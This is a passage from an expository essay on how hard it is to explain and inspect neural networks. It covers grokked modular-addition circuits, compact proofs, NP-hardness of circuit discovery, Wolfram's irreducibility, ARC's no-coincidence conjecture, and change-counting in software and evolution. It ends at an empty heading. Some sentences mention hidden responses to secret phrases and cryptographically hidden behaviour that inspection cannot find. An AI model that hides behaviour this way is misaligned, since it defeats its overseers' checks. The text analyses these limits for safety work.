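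At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. If a book is a megabyte of text, that is 250,000 books, which would take almost 700 years to read at one a day. The facts in the experiment were random, so an explanation that lets a reader recover all of them can't be much shorter.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for its small transformers. By contrast, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, suggest that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They taught one-layer transformers up to 49,920 random facts and found that the network's width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

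This result is consistent with the counting limit. The width determines the size of the layers that do the computing, and Basareh and colleagues report separately on the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every name. That table grew along with the facts, and by the counting argument it must have held most of the information. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it can't make room for new facts this way.

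These experiments also measure the most a network can hold, and a model trained on real text need not be full of random facts. Much of what it holds would be facts like those in an encyclopedia. A reader can understand how a model looks up capital cities without reading a list of every capital, so an explanation of how the model works could be far shorter than 250,000 books. But someone who wants to be sure that the model has no hidden response to a secret phrase has to check everything it stores.

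### Descriptions that are exact but explain little

Any trained model has another exact description: the training code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice). Anyone who reran the code under identical conditions would get the same weights. For a large model, this description is long. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, over 200 times as much. For a small network trained on sums, the description may be only a few pages of code, but reading the code doesn't show how the network adds. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the work needed to get from a description to an answer, and an explanation is supposed to save that work.

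Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording were more hopeful in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, even though the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such networks are much easier to understand through their objective, architecture and learning rule than through their trained weights, and guessed that the same is true of brains. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), likewise hope for a theory that starts from the architecture, data, task and learning rule. It would predict averages and broad statistics of training but leave out most details, because a complete description would be as large as the system it describes.

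Such a theory could explain why larger networks tend to predict better, or how to choose the settings for a training run. It is less useful for finding out what one trained network does. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to add on a 59-hour clock, using the same objective, architecture and learning rule and changing only the random seed. All of them learned to add, but they arranged the numbers around different circles, and the circles they used were spread roughly evenly over all the possible ones. Finding out which circles a particular network used therefore required looking inside it.

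### The network that adds by rotation

A short explanation can also be faithful without being exact, provided that it states its error. The best-known example is the explanation of a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained the transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

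The network uses the Clock method, which adds angles. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Its middle layers then combine the angles for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

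The last weights use these to calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The result is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost 1. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

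Nanda and colleagues discovered this by noticing that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only six frequencies were strong in the weights that encode the input numbers. Later layers made substantial use of five of them. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas for a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity along these ten patterns.

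They then tested the explanation by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with one frequency. Replacing the activity of all 433 with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the network's loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly harmed performance. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so most of what the explanation left out was making the network slightly worse.

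The explanation also let the researchers track learning that didn't show in test scores. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them, and found that the adding mechanism developed gradually, well before the network began to get unfamiliar sums right.

This network has more than 200,000 weights, but the explanation fits on a page because addition is so regular. If the 12,769 answers had been random, listing them would take about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A one-page explanation of a network that had memorised the list could not also give the answers.

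Even this account was incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues described what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons did the multiplication that the identities require. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still working out, in a simpler two-layer network, how the waves produce exact addition and why training finds them. All this work, much of it manual, went into one simple task.

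### Short proofs as a test of understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then looked for proofs of lower bounds on their accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the amount of computation needed to check it.

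The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how it works. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whichever number it attends to most. Wherever an explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case for the missing part.

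| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, and show that the rest follow | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder allowance for what is left out | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. With further cuts in computation, the guarantee weakens quickly. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were generally better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it tests both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

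Basing a proof on an explanation can also show that the explanation is less complete than it looks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), researchers trained 100 networks to combine reorderings of five objects. Proofs based on their explanation guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. The researchers found that many of the rest did not work the way the explanation described. Proofs based on an older, rival explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

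Yip and colleagues applied the method to the gap that Nanda's group had left, but in networks that use the Pizza method, which takes the midpoint of two numbers instead of adding their angles. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent. Without trying every input, they could prove only that it was off by no more than 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. They think the bound is loose because they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel out.

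Unexplained errors are the main obstacle to short proofs. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If they are independent, their total will usually be about 1 in either direction, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 10. If each layer can also double an error, the allowance grows about a million times over 20 layers, even if the real errors stay tiny. Gross and colleagues found that approximating four matrices separately and allowing for the worst combination of errors gave a worthless guarantee, although the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up, and suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens.

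A person also has to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way, in principle, to produce them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with one list of features. In tests on a model that writes children's stories, the guarantees were informative for part of a single layer but not for the whole model. The method treats features as if they acted separately, so every interaction between them adds to the error. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions helped. It then retained 63 per cent of its performance when only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron in one layer, compared with 10 per cent without that training.

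Researchers can get firmer guarantees by making narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a transformer's attention that hold for all sufficiently small changes to one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of similar inputs. Neither result covers inputs outside the region the researchers chose.

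### Scoring explanations in bits

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations directly by their description length. The idea comes from statistics, where the best model of some data is the one that minimises the combined length of the model and the corrections needed to recover the data from it.

For example, listing the answer to every sum on the 113-hour clock takes about 87,000 bits. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and gets 1 per cent of the sums wrong. Each correction takes about 14 bits to identify the sum and about 7 to give the right answer, so the 128 corrections add about 2,600 bits, for a total of about 3,600. A vaguer rule would be shorter but need more corrections.

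Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the error and then look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. They also require the explanation to reproduce both the final output and each part of the network to within that limit. This rules out an explanation that gives the right answers by a different method, such as a Pizza explanation of a Clock network.

One way to measure the length of an explanation is to add two amounts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, which a computer can reduce automatically. The second is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to ideas people already have. Rewriting a network in a more compact form improves the explanation only if it removes more bits from the first amount than it adds to the second. A compact form could easily fail this test by using fewer but less familiar parts.

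The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the second amount, which depends on the reader. In practice, researchers would reduce the first amount and hope that the second did not grow. Gauderis and colleagues defend this with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They point out that their theorems don't depend on it, but without some such assumption there is little reason to expect the shortest description to be readable. There may also be more than one shortest description. In the XOR networks, several explanations tied for simplest.

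### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for the opposite of that conjecture. If someone could fully explain a large language model, Cheng says, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist, and that whatever makes language models better must be the part that rules cannot capture.

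The argument uses "expert system" to mean both the rule sets people wrote in the 1980s and any possible rule set. The weakness of the 1980s rule sets doesn't show that every rule set is weak, including ones that people might extract from a trained network and that no specialist could have dictated. A model's weights, together with the program that runs them, are already an exact set of rules that performs as well as the model. Cheng could reply that nobody can read that many rules, but that difficulty comes from length and has nothing to do with the failure of expert systems.

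The modular addition network is a counterexample to the general claim, because it shows that a useful ability can be explained. The network was useful because it could solve sums it had never seen, and Nanda's group explained how it did this. Removing most of what their explanation left out improved the network. Sines and cosines also describe the network's rotations very well, although Cheng argues that human concepts are discrete and so can't fully capture continuous processes. Addition is nothing like writing an essay, so the example doesn't show that essay-writing has a short explanation.

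Cheng cites a theorem for a more modest claim, that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. If we measure a model's complexity by the simplest program that behaves exactly as the model does, this follows almost directly from the definition, because an explanation that was right on every input would be such a program. How much this matters depends on how many inputs the explanation gets wrong and which ones they are. An explanation of how a network adds is still useful if it gets a few sums wrong, but a single error could invalidate a guarantee that a model will never help to build a weapon.

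## What no inspection procedure can compute, or compute quickly

A network may have a short, faithful explanation that is still very hard to find. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish three kinds of difficulty. A question is **undecidable** if no procedure answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. A question is **intractable** if procedures exist but the time they need grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. For example, if each extra neuron doubles the work, a network of 100 neurons takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A question is merely **expensive** if more money or faster computers will eventually answer it.

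### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

The mathematician Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

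The proof turns any checker for such a property into a checker for stopping. Suppose a procedure could tell whether a program ever prints the word "attack". To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, write a new program that runs P on x, hides anything P prints, and then prints "attack". The new program prints "attack" exactly when P stops, so the procedure would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. For a different property, the last step is some other behaviour that has that property. (If a program that runs for ever without printing anything already has the property, the last step should be a behaviour that lacks it.)

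The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, as they have for Newton's square-root method, and they can build a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". The theorem also gives no reason to prefer behavioural tests to inspection, because running a program that has not yet printed "attack" doesn't show whether it will print it later.

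It also doesn't apply to a fixed network that reads inputs of limited length and stops after a fixed number of steps. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so any question about its behaviour is decidable in principle by trying them all. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, each from a list of 50,257, which allows about 10<sup>4,814</sup> full-length inputs, far too many for anyone to try.

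Rice's theorem matters more for a system that can run indefinitely and store an unlimited amount of data, such as an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Even this is an idealisation, since every real computer has limited memory.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

For fixed networks, the more relevant question is how quickly the work grows. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines this for the multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every neuron feeds all the neurons in the next layer. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The paper studies how hard it is to tell whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that is sufficient either for one given input or for every possible input.

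Both problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", as it can check a completed sudoku. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it, and the hardness results assume it.

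One of the proofs uses a network to represent the problem of finding four guests at a party who have all met one another. The network has an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each guest and one for each pair who have met. A pair's neuron switches on only if both guests' neurons do, and the output switches on only if six pairs do, because four people form six pairs. A sufficient circuit therefore needs the input, the output, six pair neurons and the neurons of all the guests in those pairs. Six pairs can involve as few as four guests only if those four have all met, so the network has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons exactly when four guests have all met one another. When the group can be any size, this problem is NP-hard, so finding the circuit is NP-hard too.

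A nearly smallest circuit might be enough in practice, but no fast method can guarantee one within, say, 10 neurons of the smallest. If one could, you could apply it to 11 linked copies of a hard network. The resulting circuit would have at most 10 surplus neurons, so at least one copy would have none and would contain an exact solution. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. On further standard assumptions, they ruled out fast methods that fail on only a few networks or that are right with high probability. These results don't by themselves exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

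Their later paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), covers more questions.

| Question about a network | For one given input | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is some circuit of at most u neurons sufficient? | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
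| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast | Unknown |

An NP-complete problem is one that is NP-hard and also in NP. The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is easy to check. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> is thought to contain harder problems than either NP or coNP. The first question belongs to Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> when it concerns every input, because even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it works on all of them.

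The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 10<sup>23</sup> sets of ten neurons. The third question is easier when the group is small, since a group of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to try.

The last question in the table can be answered quickly because it requires much less. Suppose the neurons are removed in some arbitrary order. With none removed, the network gives its usual output, and with all of them removed it doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must change the output from usual to not. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 19 tests, even among the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit in which the next neuron to be removed is essential, but most of the others may be useless.

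Many automated methods remove parts one at a time and keep each removal that does little harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example of how this can fail. A small network receives A and B and should output B. One circuit in it combines the outputs of three parts by XOR. One part computes B and the other two compute A, so the two As cancel out and leave B. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so the search stops with all three parts in place, although the part that computes B would be enough by itself.

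Asking about the average over a dataset instead of a single prediction can remove this problem. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied explanations that list enough of an input's features to make a model's answer likely. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a list with no superfluous features is NP-hard for a single prediction, even when the model is a decision tree, which is usually considered readable. Bassan and colleagues found a fast method for the average case that also works for neural networks. When adequacy is averaged over the dataset, adding a feature never makes a list less adequate, so removing features one at a time can't get stuck as it does in the XOR example.

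### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. No fast method works on every network, including networks built to encode puzzles, but training may seldom produce such networks. Satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use the same software. As far as anyone knows, no efficient translation exists for the problem of finding the smallest circuit that works on every input.

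Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail on new inputs. I would expect poor measures of success to produce the same failures, so this is weak evidence of hardness. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement are informative even if 150 would have been enough.

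The results show that design has one advantage, because a designer's documentation can supply a circuit that might take impossibly long to find by search. Anyone can then check the circuit quickly on a single input by running it. The advantage is smaller for claims about every input, because checking those can also be hard.

### Circuits with guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method for finding circuits that provably match a vision model on a whole region of inputs. The method runs the network and a candidate circuit side by side on the same image. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the network's and circuit's scores for the correct answer never differ by more than a set amount on any image within a small distance of three examples. If the proof succeeds, the method removes another part of the circuit and tries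 again.

The experiments compared this with an ordinary search that checks only the examples themselves. The parts were single neurons in one network. In the other three, they were filters, each of which detects the same pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary search | Search with proofs | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
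| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

All the circuits found with proofs held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than those from the ordinary search. In the photograph network, they averaged 19 filters rather than 16. The low figures in the last column are a reason to be cautious about circuits tested only on examples.

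In some runs on the digit network, the method also proved that a circuit was the smallest possible. It looked for small groups of neurons whose removal breaks the network. Under the conditions of the experiment, every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group, which sets a minimum size, and the circuits in those runs were exactly that size. NP-hardness therefore didn't prevent this result with 31 neurons. But these networks are thousands of times smaller than a language model, verification is itself NP-hard, and current verifiers can't handle the most capable models.

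A proof about one circuit also doesn't show whether a slightly different set of examples would have led to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by guaranteeing that the circuit stays stable when the dataset changes.

### Computations without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram's pessimism about explaining machine learning comes from his work on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update together, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and some produce patterns so irregular that Wolfram believes the only way to learn what the row looks like after a million steps is to compute every step. He calls such processes computationally irreducible.

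Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) describes very simple systems that learn. In one, each cell follows one of two rules at each step, and the goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A search changes one choice of rule at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. A person can solve the problem by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. The search normally misses this solution and finds a complicated one that happens to work.

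Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out pieces of irreducible computation that fit the training goal, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are nearby. On this view, there is no general explanation of why a trained system works. He grants that every irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, but these may not concern anything we care about.

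Wolfram has not proved that any trained network is irreducible. His evidence is largely that his small systems look complicated, and a network can look complicated until someone finds the right description, as Nanda's group did for the network that adds by rotation. Irreducibility is also mainly an obstacle to predicting a long run without carrying it out. A language model produces a token in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut for that. Inspectors want to know what holds across many runs, and they may be able to find out without predicting each run in detail.

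In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells of cellular automata into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a simpler rule that predicts the coarse cells exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A run of 11 black blocks therefore loses one block from each end at every coarse step, so we can predict that it will be gone after six coarse steps, or 18 steps of rule 146, without computing the steps in between.

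But rule 146 may not be irreducible. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. One of their coarse descriptions of rule 110 shows only that the sequence white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row. This tells us very little about the pattern, but it is guaranteed to hold however long the system runs.

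They found their descriptions by trial and error, and don't know whether the 16 failures were due to a lack of computing power or something deeper. A longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, reports that some automata with undecidable behaviour also have predictable coarse descriptions. This counters the claim that irreducibility makes prediction hopeless, but someone who needs a particular guarantee about a network may find that no coarse description provides it.

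### Whether surprising regularities have reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a conjecture much more hopeful than Wolfram's view. Eric Neyman set it out in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It builds on mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For instance, nobody has proved that every digit is equally common in pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason why any digit should be favoured.

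An explanation of why something is true can fall short of a proof. Neyman mentions that primes with a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes with a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understood roughly why, but when he wrote, their proof still required assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Neyman's conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. In a circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits, about a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,000 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 10<sup>400</sup>. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no such inputs, there is a reasonably short piece of evidence for this that a fast checker will accept. The checker must also reject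 all evidence for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, so it can't simply accept everything. The evidence need not be a proof, because the checker may be wrong about a few circuits.

If something similar holds for neural networks, there might be a reason people could check for why a network never gives a dangerous answer to any of an astronomical number of inputs. The conjecture is unproved, and it concerns only whether the evidence exists, not how to find it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a weak version implies much stronger ones, given an extra assumption. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a developer can hide some kinds of behaviour in a network so that no efficient inspection will find them.

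ARC has since turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. For a behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion, sampling needs about a billion runs to find one case. A method that could estimate such a rate from the weights with less computation would give researchers a practical reason to study the network's internals.

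## What counting changes can show

Counting how many parts of a system have changed takes much less work than explaining what the parts do. Software companies can get this count from their records of programmers' edits, biologists by comparing two genomes, and AI developers by subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones. The method has produced its best results on software that people wrote, although it seems well suited to trained and evolved systems because it doesn't require knowing what any part is for.

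### Edits and faults in software

Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, studied 1.5 million lines of code from a telephone switching system, which a few hundred developers had changed about 130,000 times. Using records up to March 1994, the researchers tried to predict how many faults would turn up in each of 80 modules over the next two years.

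The number of past changes predicted faults much better than a module's length did. A module with twice as many changes tended to have about twice as many faults, and adding length to the model improved the prediction no more than chance would. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of independent paths through a program, didn't help either, because they rose and fell almost exactly with length. The age of the changes did improve the prediction. Of two modules with the same number of changes, the one whose changes were a year older on average had about a third fewer faults. The best model gave the most weight to large and recent changes.

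This does not prove that the changes caused the faults. Graves and colleagues found that assuming each module would keep its previous share of the faults worked about as well as using its age and number of changes. Some modules may have had harder jobs, which led to both more changes and more faults. The best model was also unstable. In the two-year data, a change lost about half its influence each year, but in a one-year period within that data, it lost 95 per cent in three months.

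In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) studied the first major update to Windows Server 2003, which had 45 million lines of code in 2,465 compiled files. "Code churn" is the amount of code that programmers add, alter or delete over a period. Raw totals, such as lines changed and number of edits, explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in defects per thousand lines. Relative measures, such as the share of a file's lines that had changed, explained 81 per cent. Using the relative measures, Nagappan and Ball also correctly classified about 89 per cent of the files as fault-prone or not.

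The two studies seem to disagree about raw counts because they predicted different things. Graves and colleagues predicted the number of faults in a module, which tends to be higher in big modules that get a lot of work. Nagappan and Ball predicted faults per line, so they had to adjust the change count for size too. Some of their success may come from dividing both measures by length, which tends to make them rise and fall together even if nothing else connects them. But the share of source files changed, which is not divided by length, was almost as closely related to defects.

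Both studies also depended on how people kept records. Version-control software misses repeated edits that a programmer makes before saving a file to the shared store. At the telephone company, the international division filed about four fault reports for a problem that the domestic division would have reported once. Graves and colleagues had to correct for this difference in reporting before comparing modules.

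### Steady mutations and slowing gains

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh food, and they regularly freeze samples. For *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli* (2009), Barrick, Yu and colleagues sequenced bacteria from six points in time in one population and counted the mutations separating each from the ancestor.

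| Generation | Mutations |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 28 |
| 15,000 | 36 |
| 20,000 | 45 |
| 40,000 | 653 |

For the first 20,000 generations, mutations accumulated almost steadily. Fitness, measured by how well the bacteria competed against their ancestor, rose quickly at first and then much more slowly. A biologist who saw only these two trends would probably conclude that most of the mutations had no effect on fitness. Such mutations spread by chance at a constant rate, so biologists often treat a steady count as a sign of them.

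Barrick and colleagues had four reasons to reject that conclusion:

- All 26 single-letter mutations they found inside genes changed the protein that the gene makes. If the same mutations had fallen at random, the chance of this was 0.07 per cent.
- They had data on 14 of the mutated regions from the other 11 populations, and 12 of these had also mutated in at least one of them.
- Almost every mutation in the earlier samples was still there in the later ones.
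- Researchers had tested mutations in nine genes or regions separately, and eight gave the bacteria an advantage.

So nearly all the early mutations were beneficial, although the count alone suggested the opposite. Barrick and colleagues think the count may have stayed steady because small improvements are more plentiful than large ones. Some early mutations also had harmful side effects, which later mutations could correct.

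By generation 26,500, some of the bacteria had a fault in the gene mutT, which helps prevent copying errors. Their descendants took over the population, and the mutation rate rose about 70-fold. At the earlier pace, the bacteria would have had about 90 mutations by generation 40,000, but they had 653. Of the 599 new single-letter mutations, 553 were of the type that a broken mutT gene causes. In total, 83 of the 599 left the protein unchanged, slightly more than the 72 expected by chance, so most of the later mutations probably had little or no effect on fitness.

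The meaning of a mutation count therefore changed partway through a single experiment. In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) found that each of the 12 populations had evolved its own rates for different kinds of mutation, so equal counts in two populations need not mean equal amounts of adaptation. Losing 23,293 letters of DNA also counts as one mutation, the same as changing a single letter. Weighting each mutation by its benefit would not fully solve the problem, because that benefit can depend on how many other bacteria carry the mutation. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports such effects for five mutations that were common early in the experiment.

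### Credit for surviving

Researchers who evolve programs on a computer have tried to count only the changes that matter. In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed giving each component of an evolving population, such as a gene, a counter that goes up by one for each unit of time the component survives. They reasoned that a component is probably useful if it keeps being copied when selection could have removed it.

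But components can also survive by luck. Bedau and Packard, with Emile Snyder, therefore compared each population with a "neutral shadow", a second simulation with the same number of births and deaths, but with the individuals that reproduce or die chosen at random. If components in the shadow hardly ever score above 200, a component that scores 500 in the real population has probably survived through more than luck.

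A 1998 study applied these activity statistics to the fossil record, using families of animals as the components. Useful novelty appeared to keep accumulating without limit in the fossil record, but not in the artificial systems tested. Because no one can run a neutral shadow of the history of life, the fossil analysis could only rest on the assumption that a family's appearance in the record was itself a sign of success.

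A useless component can still score highly if it is attached to a useful one. Bacteria in Lenski's experiment inherit the whole genome at once, so a neutral mutation in a successful line lasts as long as the mutation that made the line successful. The shadow doesn't correct for this, because none of its lines has an advantage that other mutations could benefit from.

In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and colleagues presented a set of measures for open-ended evolution. They count only the lineages that still have descendants at a later date. In digital organisms, they also remove the parts of each program that can be disabled without loss of fitness. They then measure how much the remaining programs have changed since the last check, how many have never appeared before, how diverse they are, and how complex the most complex one is. A population that keeps cycling through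 the same ten designs scores high on change but zero on novelty after the first cycle.

MODES has to test every part to remove the useless ones, so it relies on experiment as well as counting. Such tests are practical on a computer. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a simulation in which researchers measured the effect of every mutation. Most mutations were either lethal or close to harmless. Lethal ones became rarer as the networks evolved, so the same number of random changes would have done less damage at the end of the run than at the start.

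### What a complete ancestry explains

Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used a complete record of ancestry in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They evolved small self-copying programs in a system called Avida, where programs earned extra computing time by performing logical operations. The hardest operation was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was. The programs that evolved EQU did so by building on the simpler operations.

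In one population, the researchers traced the line of descent from the original ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU. The line had 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. EQU depended on the step just before it appeared, even though that step roughly halved the program's fitness and looks like a mistake by itself. When the researchers reversed that change in the program that could perform EQU, the ability disappeared.

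The researchers needed the order of the changes and a way to undo them one at a time to discover this, because neither the count of 111 nor the finished program would have revealed it. This mainly showed them how the ability arose and which changes it depended on. They still had to study the finished program's instructions to find out how it performed EQU.

### Changed weights in a neural network

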